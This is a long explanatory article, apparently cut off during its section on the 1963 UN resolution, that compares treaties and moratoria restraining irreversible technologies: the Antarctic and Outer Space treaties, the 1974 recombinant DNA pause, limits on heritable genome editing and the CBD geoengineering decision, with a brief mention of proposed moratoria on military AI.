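# Treaties and moratoria by which rivals forbade or postponed irreversible technologies

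## Which agreements are in question, and what did each forbid or postpone?

During and after the Cold War, parties that disagreed about much else agreed not to take certain technological steps. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists in the United States asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. Many countries have laws against heritable genome editing, a change to the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm that passes to descendants, and scientific bodies have urged restraint where no law applies. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a United Nations treaty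 on protecting living nature, called on governments to hold off from geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate.

This kind of restraint is puzzling because it can give an advantage to a rival that does not hold back. A state that forgoes a weapon may find that its adversary has built it, and a laboratory that postpones an experiment may see another laboratory publish the result. There is also no higher authority to make states comply. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, a profile by an American non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, lists a secretariat in Buenos Aires but no administrative body to oversee the treaty's implementation.

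The same puzzle has come up with artificial intelligence. In *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, Cleobury (2024) urged states to consider suspending some military uses of AI because he saw little prospect of new treaties on the subject. The five cases differ a good deal, so they are useful precedents for AI only if one knows what kind of agreement each was. Only the agreements on Antarctica and outer space were treaties between Cold War adversaries.

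### The forms that restraint can take

The strongest legal form is the treaty, a written agreement that binds only the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept it under their own constitutional procedures. The timing of a treaty's entry into force matters to rivals because a state that is bound while its adversary remains free is at a disadvantage. The Antarctic Treaty, whose text the UK Government's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) reproduces, could not enter into force until all twelve signatories had ratified it. The Outer Space Treaty, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), needed only five ratifications, but three had to come from the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, so neither superpower could be bound without the other.

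A COP decision is a text adopted by the Conference of the Parties, the governing meeting of a convention. The convention legally binds its members, but the decisions usually do not, and their wording tends to reflect this. The CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* sets out the passage on geoengineering, which opens by inviting governments "to consider the guidance below". The request to ensure that no such activities take place appears only within that guidance. ETC Group (2024), an organisation that campaigns against geoengineering, calls the result a "de facto moratorium". The phrase fairly describes what the parties asked for, but the decision is still an invitation and not an obligation.

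National law has courts and police behind it, which international agreements mostly lack, but it stops at the border. A doctor forbidden to edit embryos in one country can look for another. Governments can also restrain research through funding, without passing a law. In the 1970s, American legislators proposed various federal, state and local controls on recombinant DNA, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Instead, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded most of the work, governed it through guidelines and could withhold support.

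The loosest form of agreement is the voluntary pause. According to Cleobury, who heads arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a government announces that it will stop some military activity, which binds it politically but not legally, and it can revoke the promise at any time. Such promises seldom come with verification, or ways to check that the other party is complying. An outsider would notice a nuclear test, but not quiet preparations for one. Cleobury still thinks these pauses are worth having, because a promise becomes harder to break once states have kept it for many years. His example is nuclear testing, where a treaty banning all tests has never entered into force and much of the restraint depends on the pause by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. But by his own account, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all stopped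 making fissile material for weapons, and their example has not brought China or Pakistan to negotiate a treaty on it.

A pause among scientists has even less authority behind it. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked others to join them in "voluntarily deferring" certain experiments. A division of the National Research Council, an American scientific body, endorsed the request, but the group had no power over laboratories in the United States or abroad.

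### Bans and moratoria

How firmly an agreement binds is separate from how long it lasts. A permanent ban has no end date, so anyone who wants to take the forbidden step must first get the ban changed or leave the agreement. A moratorium suspends an activity for a set time or until stated conditions hold. Cleobury reserves the word for voluntary suspensions by states, but a moratorium can also be binding or come from people other than states.

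The two "permanent" bans both allow parties to withdraw. The preamble of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes "forever", but parties can leave, slowly, after a review conference. Since June 1991, when the treaty had been in force for thirty years, any state with decision rights has been able to call one. If a majority there approves an amendment that has still not entered into force two years later, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect after two more years. Leaving this way therefore requires a stalled amendment and at least four years. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, is much easier to leave, at least on paper, because any party may withdraw on one year's written notice without giving a reason.

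How a moratorium works depends mostly on the condition for ending it and on who judges whether that condition has been met. Berg and his co-signatories asked for a delay until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate methods to prevent the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the following year to review the evidence, where the pause could be ended. The geoengineering decision is harder to satisfy because it requires both an adequate scientific basis and appropriate consideration of the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. The paragraph names no body to decide whether these conditions are met.

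That test may be impossible to pass for solar geoengineering, the reflection of sunlight back into space to cool the planet. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents an article in which the law scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and others argue that no small trial could reveal what the technique would do to the climate, so any programme able to supply the evidence would impose the very risks under study. If they are right, "until" in the 2010 decision amounts to "never" for this technique. They want no outdoor experiments and no development of it at all. The United Nations Environment Programme argued in a working paper of May 2026 that solar geoengineering is not a viable response at present, but that continued research under global oversight would be prudent. The two sides therefore also disagree about whether the pause could ever end.

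### What makes a step irreversible

An irreversible step is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with far more money or effort than the step itself took. The usual argument for postponing such a step is that waiting keeps the choice open until people know more, an advantage economists call option value. The steps in the five cases are hard to undo for different reasons, some physical and some strategic.

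Physically irreversible technologies change matter or living things in ways that are hard or impossible to undo. The biologists of 1974 worried about *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium in which laboratories copied recombinant DNA. Some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. New DNA could therefore spread from a laboratory culture into populations from which no one could remove it. A heritable edit may pass to children and grandchildren, and removing it would require editing embryos again.

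An operator could switch off solar geoengineering on any given day, but an abrupt stop would make temperatures rebound sharply, because reflecting sunlight does nothing about the greenhouse gases that cause the warming. Wewerinke-Singh speaks of a dependence that would bind generations to come. The wider half of the definition is meant to cover this kind of irreversibility, where stopping is possible but harmful.

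All of these fears are about the future, and they can be wrong. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that they were judging potential risks with little data. Within a few years, according to the National Library of Medicine, experience with engineered genes had shown that the dangers were minimal.

A step is strategically irreversible when other people's responses to it are hard to undo. A state can dismantle a military base in Antarctica, but the territorial claim that the base supports and the counter-claims it provokes are much harder to retract. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty addresses this by providing that nothing a state does on the continent while the treaty is in force, including running a scientific station, can count for or against a claim to territory. It also bars states from making new claims or enlarging old ones. Weapons in orbit raise a similar problem. A state could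 bring down the first satellite carrying a warhead, but by then its rival might well have launched one too, and each would have a reason to keep its own.

Some agreements are of both kinds. The Antarctic Treaty also forbids nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, which would leave long-lasting traces, and the Outer Space Treaty obliges its parties to avoid harmful contamination of the moon and other celestial bodies. The difference between the kinds affects who has to agree. One careless laboratory could release an organism, so a pause on such work has to cover every laboratory able to do it, and Berg's group accordingly addressed scientists throughout the world. An arms race needs at least two capable competitors, and an agreement between them can be enough to prevent it.

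### The five agreements compared

| Agreement | Date | Parties | Step restrained | Legal form | Duration | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Signed December 1959, in force June 1961 | 12 signatories, now 58 parties | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests; nuclear explosions and radioactive waste; new territorial claims | Binding treaty | No end date | None; amendment by unanimity, slow withdrawal |
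| Outer Space Treaty | Signed January 1967, in force October 1967 | 115 parties in June 2024 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies; military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies; national claims in space | Binding treaty | No end date | None; withdrawal on one year's notice |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Letter of July 1974 | 11 signatories, addressing scientists worldwide | Two types of experiment: new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes in bacteria; animal virus DNA joined to self-copying DNA | Voluntary moratorium | About seven months, to the Asilomar conference of February 1975 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate methods to prevent spread |
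| Restraints on heritable genome editing | No single date | Individual states and scientific bodies | Pregnancies from edited embryos, eggs or sperm | National laws and non-binding appeals | Varies by country and appeal | Repeal, for laws; for appeals, usually evidence of safety and often public agreement |
| Geoengineering decision under the CBD | 2010, reaffirmed in 2024 | 196 parties, without the United States | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except small controlled studies | COP decision, not binding | Open-ended | Adequate scientific basis and consideration of the wider risks |

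The current membership figures come from Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, from the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* and, for the biodiversity convention, from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). Compared with the agreements' legal forms, these figures suggest a trade-off between membership and legal strength, since the agreement with the most members has by far the softest wording, but five cases cannot prove a rule. Legal strength is also a poor guide to compliance. The National Library of Medicine describes the 1974 pause, which bound no one, as "universally observed". Nobody had the means to verify that, but it is a better record than many binding agreements have.

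Every restraint in the table is also narrower than is commonly assumed. According to the Arms Control Association, the Outer Space Treaty does not stop states from sending ballistic missiles through space, whatever warheads they carry. Soldiers may work in Antarctica if they are there for science. Berg's group asked researchers to consider carefully any plans to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to defer the work. The geoengineering decision exempts small studies in a controlled setting if researchers need specific data and assess the environmental impact beforehand.

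### Who the rivals were

In Antarctica and in space the main rivals were the United States and the Soviet Union, and each treaty bound both from the start. The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty also disagreed about territorial claims. Article IV protects the positions of states that had made claims, states that believed they had grounds for one, and states that recognised no claims. New rivalries have since emerged. Ferrada counts 29 parties with decision rights, including Russia and Ukraine, and each has a practical veto because the group decides by consensus. At its May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima the group admitted none of the three states whose applications it considered, and Ferrada traces part of the deadlock to the war between Russia and Ukraine.

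Fewer states' promises mattered for space weapons. Most states that joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 had no means of putting a weapon into orbit, so they gave up little by promising not to.

The parties to the 1974 pause were scientists, who were rivals in that their laboratories competed for discoveries and they disagreed about the danger. The signatories of the letter asking for the pause included leading researchers such as Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose experiments had helped make the technique work. Many other scientists protested against the letter. The dispute did not set governments against each other, and no country's national security was at stake.

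No single negotiation has covered heritable genome editing, so there is no single pair of rivals. Countries differ in what they allow, and those who favour restraint are divided on a more basic question. Some hold that no one should ever alter the genes of future generations, while others object only to doing it before it is safe. Both groups can sign the same appeal today, but they would disagree once there was evidence that it was safe.

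Nearly every state belongs to the biodiversity convention, and its decisions need consensus, so governments with very different interests all had to accept the text on geoengineering. The United States, one of the countries best able to carry out geoengineering, has never ratified the convention. The 2010 decision extends its invitation to "other Governments" as well as parties, which includes the United States, but the United States has no vote on what the parties adopt.

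## How did Cold War rivals agree to demilitarise Antarctica?

By the mid-1950s Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and had made none of their own, but each reserved the right to. Russia and the United States still hold that position, as the Washington research institute CSIS notes in *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*.

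The International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of scientific exchange among 67 countries in 1957 and 1958, made the stand-off more urgent. The claimants did not press their claims while it lasted, and the Soviet Union used the time to set up semi-permanent stations in territory that Australia claimed. With the programme due to end on 31 December 1958, the Eisenhower administration feared that the Soviet bloc would make its own claims. The historian Ryan Musto traces the administration's thinking in *Cold Calculations*, which draws on archives in several countries.

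The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers, wanted the United States to claim all the Antarctic territory it plausibly could. Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, thought this would alienate allies and do nothing to check the Soviet Union. He wanted to bring the Soviet Union into an agreement to demilitarise the continent, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sided with him. In the spring of 1958 the United States invited the seven claimants, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa to negotiate a treaty, and all of them accepted. After a year of preparatory talks, the twelve countries met in Washington from 15 October to 1 December 1959.

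Some of Washington's motives were self-interested. Herman Phleger, the lawyer who led the American delegation and chaired the conference, later recalled a worry that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles could reach South America, southern Africa, Australia and New Zealand from Antarctic bases. According to a former national security adviser, the Defense Department went along with demilitarisation only because it expected "a great propaganda gain". Daniels hoped to constrain Communist China if it ever became active on the continent.

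The Americans also preferred to negotiate outside the United Nations, where the non-aligned states and the Soviet Union's allies would have had a say. In 1956 India had prepared a General Assembly proposal to demilitarise Antarctica and ban nuclear tests there, partly because Indian officials feared that explosions might dislodge the ice cap and stop the monsoon. The claimant states put pressure on India, and it never introduced the proposal.

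It helped the conference that no state had yet built a missile base in Antarctica, so neither superpower had anything to dismantle. As Musto (2019) observes in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, the treaty kept an already demilitarised continent that way. Better relations between the superpowers also helped. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had visited the United States in September 1959, and delegates from both blocs remarked on the warmer mood. Musto thinks the treaty was perhaps the only lasting gain from that thaw.

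### How the articles work

The treaty, published in the United Nations Treaty Series, has fourteen short articles. Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", naming bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests only as examples. Because expeditions depended heavily on military ships, aircraft and crews, the article allows military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose. Whether an activity is lawful therefore depends on its purpose, which outsiders cannot always tell, since a satellite antenna, for example, looks the same whether it serves scientists or a navy.

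Article VI applies the treaty to everything south of 60 degrees South, including the ice shelves, but preserves states' rights on the high seas, so a submarine carrying nuclear weapons may still pass through the Southern Ocean.

Sovereignty was a harder problem than weapons. A treaty on how to use a territory would normally depend on who governs it, and the twelve governments had no chance of agreeing on that. Article IV let them sign anyway by leaving every position as it was. Argentina kept its claim, the United States kept its grounds for making one, and neither had to accept the other's view.

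Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removed much of the reason to compete for territory by providing that activity on the ice counts neither for nor against a claim. Without the treaty, Australia had reason to fear that each further year of Soviet occupation at stations in the Australian sector would strengthen a Soviet title, and therefore reason to respond. Under Article IV, the stations could neither support a Soviet claim nor weaken the Australian one. Australia lost nothing by leaving them alone, and the Soviet Union could stay without conceding that it was on Australian soil.

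The bar on new and enlarged claims lasts only "while the present Treaty is in force". If the treaty collapsed, the existing claims would remain, which gives both claimants and non-claimants a reason to preserve it. The claims have not faded. When Argentina ratified the treaty's environmental protocol in 1993, it declared that nothing in it affected Argentine sovereignty south of the sixtieth parallel. The declaration appears in the United Nations' copy of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991).

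Article IV leaves ownership of the territory unsettled, so states also disagree about whose police and courts have authority there. Article VIII deals with this by making inspectors, exchanged scientists and their staff subject only to their own country's law, wherever on the continent they are. For everyone else, the treaty provides only that the states concerned consult each other.

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets each state with decision rights name observers from among its own nationals, who may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They may inspect all stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. The same states may also observe any area from the air. An inspecting state needs neither permission nor evidence of wrongdoing. Every party must also give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military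 personnel or equipment it intends to bring in. The superpowers could accept inspections more easily in Antarctica than at home because no inspector would enter undisputed American or Soviet territory.

The United States has used its right to inspect more than any other country, carrying out sixteen unannounced inspections since 1961, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point.

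The treaty gives decision rights to its consultative parties. Under Article IX, the twelve original signatories hold this status permanently. A state that joins later holds it only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica. The parties have never agreed how much research that means, according to the South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2025). All the consultative parties at the meeting must approve every measure.

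Amendments under Article XII also require unanimity. Once all the consultative parties have ratified a change, the other parties have two years to accept it, or they are treated as having left the treaty. The delegates disagreed about how long the treaty should last. Their compromise seems to have been the right to call a review conference after thirty years, which can open a slow way out of the treaty.

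### Who wanted the nuclear ban?

Article V prohibits nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica. Article I already bans weapons tests, so Article V's ban on explosions extends the prohibition to "peaceful nuclear explosions", which some scientists in the 1950s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours, reach minerals or study the earth's crust. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission had set up Project Plowshare to develop them.

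Scholars disagree about who deserves credit for the ban. According to Musto's summary, the geographer Paul Arthur Berkman sees the superpowers as having led the effort cooperatively. Moore (2008), in *Particular generalisation*, finds American policy "less enlightened than it is frequently portrayed". He emphasises the influence of the anti-nuclear movement and argues that Washington first opposed a test ban because it hoped to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests.

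Musto also concludes that Washington resisted more strongly than any other government, but he thinks it was defending only the right to conduct peaceful explosions. By his account, weapons tests were never in dispute at the conference, because all twelve delegations agreed from the start that Article I prohibited them. Moore's account fits the earlier years somewhat better. In 1956, American officials assured India only that they had no plans "at present" to test weapons in Antarctica, and they did not want a vote on the question. The two historians disagree less than they seem to, since nobody at the time had a technical way to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test.

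The order of events at the conference does not support Berkman's account. On 19 October 1959 Argentina surprised the other delegations by proposing a ban on all nuclear explosions. The American, Soviet, British and French delegations thought the conference was the wrong place for the subject, and Argentina withdrew the proposal the next day. Other southern states kept raising the subject. Australia pointed out that winds from Antarctica would carry fallout over its southern population. Chile thought it contradictory for a treaty devoted to peace to allow explosions that might kill people in neighbouring countries. South Africa and New Zealand, however, accepted peaceful explosions in principle.

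On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise that would allow non-military explosions after notice and consultation. According to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, the Soviet delegates wanted to remove this exception and make the ban total. They argued that the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. The United States liked the compromise because consultation gave no country a veto.

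The Argentine government was divided over the consultation rule. President Arturo Frondizi told an American diplomat that it was perfectly satisfactory, but his foreign ministry disagreed, citing public alarm over nuclear tests that the United States had carried out above the South Atlantic in 1958. The diplomat suspected that the ministry and the armed forces had stirred up some of this alarm themselves, and he noted that local elections were due in March. On 10 November the Argentine congress passed a resolution against any nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and the next day the Argentine delegation in Washington asked for a permanent ban.

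This left the Americans isolated, and Larkin Farinholt, a science adviser on their delegation, worried that the United States would appear to be fighting for nuclear explosions in the Antarctic. The Soviet delegation then said it could accept explosions if every consultative party consented. That amounted to a Soviet veto, which American policy had ruled out in disarmament agreements since the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The State Department authorised Phleger to accept the proposal anyway. Before the delegations could settle the matter, the Soviets changed their position again, and on 24 November Phleger agreed to the ban. He said he did so only to obtain a treaty and that the Soviet arguments had not persuaded him.

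The remaining disagreement was over a clause in the final text that lets any later international agreement on nuclear energy replace Article V in Antarctica, if all the consultative parties have joined it. The Soviet delegation wavered but accepted the clause after finding itself alone against the other eleven. All twelve delegations agreed to the article on 28 November, three days before they signed the treaty.

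The United States called the conference, insisted on including the Soviet Union and gave up the option of making its own claims, but it was the last important holdout on nuclear explosions. Argentina raised the issue and made it clear by mid-November that it would not sign without an acceptable clause, so the southern states did exert real pressure. Musto nevertheless gives most weight to the Soviet Union's unpredictable behaviour, which made American officials fear they would lose the whole treaty. This is the least secure part of his account, because it relies largely on Western guesses about Soviet motives. The British thought the Soviet Union feared a disguised American weapons test. Phleger suspected that it was seeking an advantage in the separate Geneva talks on ending nuclear tests, during which the superpowers had stopped testing.

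Washington gave up little by conceding the ban on nuclear explosions. American officials belatedly realised that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown a special interest in Antarctic explosions. The State Department also reasoned that a ban covering an uninhabited continent would not affect the status of nuclear weapons in more important places. The Defense Department had accepted the treaty only on condition that it set no precedent for outer space, but Phleger soon told the Senate that it did.

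Article V bans the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica but not nuclear power, and the United States ran a reactor at its McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972. Musto counts 438 recorded malfunctions. After an inspection found cracks, the Americans dismantled the reactor and shipped it home. In keeping with the waste ban, they later spent several summers digging up and removing nearly 12,400 tons of soil that the reactor had slightly contaminated.

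### The mining ban and the year 2048

The 1959 treaty has no rule on minerals. As interest in them grew, the consultative parties spent years negotiating one, and in Wellington in June 1988 they adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. It was based on the assumption that careful regulation could make mining compatible with protecting the environment.

Australia had helped negotiate the minerals convention, but on 22 May 1989 its prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that it would not sign and called for a ban on mining instead. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him that August, and in October the consultative parties agreed to hold a special meeting on comprehensive protection, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol*. No state ever ratified the convention, according to *The Antarctic Treaty System*, a handbook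 of the treaty's documents. Two claimant states had in effect stopped an agreement that the whole group had taken years to reach, which shows that the consensus principle can help restraint as well as hinder it.

The consultative parties negotiated a replacement for the 1988 minerals convention in four sessions in less than a year. They adopted it on 4 October 1991 as the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol. The protocol designates Antarctica as a natural reserve and requires states to assess the environmental impact of their activities beforehand. Article 7 bans any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. The protocol could not enter into force until all 26 states that were then consultative parties had ratified it. Japan ratified last, in December 1997, and the protocol took effect on 14 January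 1998.

The mining ban in Article 7 of the protocol has no end date. Many people believe it expires in 2048 because of a review clause that takes effect fifty years after the protocol did. Until January 2048, the consultative parties can lift the ban only by unanimous agreement. From then on, any one of them may also request a conference to review the protocol.

Lifting the ban through a review conference would require several steps:

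1. A majority of all the parties to the protocol must adopt the amendment, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
2. The amendment must come with a binding legal regime for mining, including an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. It must also protect the interests of all the states that Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty covers.
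3. Three-quarters of the consultative parties must ratify it, or 22 of today's 29, and these must include every one of the 26.

Any of the 26 could therefore block the change by doing nothing. They include Argentina, Australia, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A majority that wanted mining would also have to write a convention like the one the parties dropped in 1989.

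The protection has a weak point, however, in Article 25 of the protocol. If a review conference adopts an amendment to lift the mining ban and it has not entered into force three years later, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years after that. Adopting the amendment would require a majority at the conference and the votes of at least 20 of the original 26 consultative parties. The draft of April 1991 would have required every consultative party to agree to any change, but the United States insisted on an easier review. A state that wanted to mine could leave the protocol in about 2053 at the earliest. It would still be bound by the Antarctic Treaty, with its inspections and its freeze on claims, but that treaty does not prohibit mining.

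The consultative parties have tried to correct the misconception that the protocol expires in 2048. In 2016 they passed a resolution noting that it does not and declaring their firm commitment to the ban, as the Australian Antarctic Division reported in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). A declaration adopted in Helsinki in 2023 repeated the point. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* objects that these non-binding statements do not mention the possibility of a review. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 its opponents will have a procedure for challenging it that they lack today.

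The parties have been much slower to accept costs than to restate principles. In 2005 they agreed on rules, in an annex to the protocol, for who pays for environmental emergencies such as oil spills. The annex needs approval from every state that was a consultative party in 2005. Daily Maverick (2025) found that it was still not in force, with Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States yet to approve it.

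### Strains, and the meeting of May 2026

The main worry about the military rules today is equipment with both scientific and military uses. Four Chinese stations can operate as reference stations for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, according to a report cited by The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group. Plans for the newest station, Qinling, also included a satellite ground station that might pick up signals from Australia and New Zealand. Neither use would clearly break Article I, because scientists also need navigation and communications. CSIS points out in *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* that China and Russia can build stations wherever they choose, since no international body has to approve them. China has proposed a sixth station and Russia plans a new one.

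In January 2026 an American team used the inspection rights in Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty to spend five days inspecting Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. A former White House official said Washington suspects Beijing of using its stations for military as well as civilian purposes, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson replied that China's activities comply with the treaty system. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean 2026) treats the inspection and a State Department statement of support for the treaty as evidence that American policy has not changed. A change had seemed possible because the United States registered late for the 2025 consultative meeting and contributed little, after supplying more than a tenth of the main papers the year before, according to one observer quoted in Daily Maverick.

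More than 400 people attended the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May. The 29 consultative parties created two specially protected areas, revised the management plans of thirteen others and recommended that governments make fuller use of the treaty's system for exchanging information. They also welcomed the American inspection report, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The inspected stations included some run by China and Russia, which can withhold consensus just as the other consultative parties can.

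The parties could not agree on larger decisions at the Hiroshima meeting. An overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species because the loss of sea ice threatens its survival, but China and Russia opposed it, according to *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (Jiji Press, 2026). The parties agreed only to use existing tools and continue monitoring the birds. Belarus, Canada and Türkiye applied unsuccessfully for consultative status. Ukraine has been blocking Belarus, while China and Russia have been blocking Canada, according to Daily Maverick (2026).

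There is a similar dispute over fishing. China and Russia blocked the renewal of a conservation measure on krill, the small crustaceans that much Antarctic wildlife eats, and several parties complained that the region's largest catch in decades followed. ASOC's *ATCM 2026* (2026), a statement by a coalition of conservation groups, calls the pace of decision-making "dangerously slow".

These deadlocks do not weaken the bans of 1959, which stay in force unless every consultative party agrees to change them. The need for unanimous agreement also makes it very hard for the parties to add new restrictions. Their next meeting is due to open in Incheon, South Korea, on 17 May 2027, and they will still be working on a common framework for tourism, which has been growing quickly.

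## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union keep nuclear weapons out of orbit?

On 22 September 1960, less than ten months after the signing of the Antarctic Treaty, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the treaty's principle should extend to outer space, a precedent his Defense Department had not wanted. Under his plan, no nation would put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the United Nations would verify every launch in advance. Galloway (1997), in *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, quotes his argument that barriers to agreement were "lower than they will ever be again" because no state yet had vested interests in space. He warned that before many years "the point of no return may have passed".

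Moscow had already refused a similar plan, an inspection system for outer space that the Western powers included in a partial disarmament package in August 1957. At the time, the Soviet Union was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Outer Space Treaty*. Between 1960 and 1962, Soviet disarmament plans reserved space for peaceful uses, but only if the United States gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. The Western powers replied that giving up the bases would upset the military balance.

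The Americans had insisted on inspection and the Soviet Union on the removal of the bases, and neither would accept the other's condition. By October 1963 both had dropped their conditions.

### The explosions of 1962

Military planners considered exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage missiles and satellites, and keeping them on satellites, ready to drop on targets on Earth. Buono's *The Cosmic Bomb* (2025) traces American interest in such explosions to the physicist Nicholas Christofilos. After Sputnik, he suggested that a nuclear blast at the right altitude would trap electrons in the Earth's magnetic field, creating a shell of radiation that might disable any missile passing through it. Three secret American tests in August and September 1958 confirmed that the electrons stayed trapped.

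In July 1962 the United States carried out the largest nuclear test in space, Starfish Prime, exploding a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, some 900 miles away, street lamps went out and telephone service failed. Radiation from the explosion also wore out the solar cells of satellites, including a Soviet one and Britain's first. Buono counts at least six damaged satellites, while Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, counts eight of the 24 then in orbit.

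President John F. Kennedy was trying to send astronauts to the moon through this radiation. Less than a month after the test, he told officials there was little use in warning the Russians about electrons "and then going ahead and doing it ourselves". He did not want any test that might interfere with the next American astronaut's flight.

The damage done by Starfish Prime, to which Porteous traces the Outer Space Treaty, helps explain the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which forbade nuclear explosions in space. It explains the ban on stationing weapons in orbit less well, because a warhead that sits in orbit without exploding creates no radiation belt. When senior American officials met on 8 October 1963 to settle their position on "bombs in orbit", they discussed inspection, spy satellites and Congress, but the record of the meeting does not mention radiation. Starfish Prime probably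 helped bring about the ban indirectly, because the worldwide anger it caused made any further military use of space more unpopular.

### How Washington gave up inspection

The United States wanted to protect its spy satellites, whose existence the government kept secret. Kennedy's order of 26 May 1962, reproduced in FAS's *National Security Action Memorandums (NSAM)*, set up a committee to find a negotiating position on space that would not compromise them. Canada had recently surprised American negotiators by proposing a ban on nuclear weapons in space separate from any wider disarmament plan.

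The committee initially recommended opposing the Canadian idea because it did not provide for inspection. But its members did not want inspection. Defense officials feared that foreigners allowed near American spacecraft would learn what the satellites could do. The committee also doubted that existing instruments could detect a small warhead and knew that the United States had no way to identify one in orbit.

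Kennedy did not accept the committee's reasoning. In July he asked whether the government had to insist on inspection in every area of disarmament, and whether a declared ban, with each side monitoring the other by its own means, might serve American interests. He approved that approach on 2 October 1962 over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who warned that the Soviet Union could develop an orbital weapon in secret "with no fear of being overtaken". Two weeks later American officials sounded out the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. Both again demanded the removal of American bases.

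The approach came during the Cuban missile crisis, and Buono thinks the narrow escape made both governments keener on arms control. By the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union also had useful spy satellites and had stopped denouncing American ones. It could now accept a ban on bombs in orbit without also wanting to ban photography from orbit.

Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, cleared up the remaining misunderstanding. He knew the Soviet side well. His oral history, ADST's *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (1998), records that he had worked on Soviet military doctrine at the RAND Corporation and on intelligence estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told him privately that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection, and Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on it. Gromyko soon proposed a ban publicly,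 on 19 September, without mentioning bases. Porteous credits much of this progress to Garthoff's own initiative. She may give one conversation too much weight, since Kennedy had been ready to do without inspection for a year, but Soviet officials seem not to have known this before Garthoff told Usachev.

### Resolution 1884

The two governments agreed on the substance of a ban before they agreed on its form. Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement. Kennedy preferred a General Assembly resolution, which other countries could sponsor and which would avoid trouble in Congress. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records Secretary of State Dean Rusk saying that they were starting at the bottom of the ladder of obligations and would see how far up they went.

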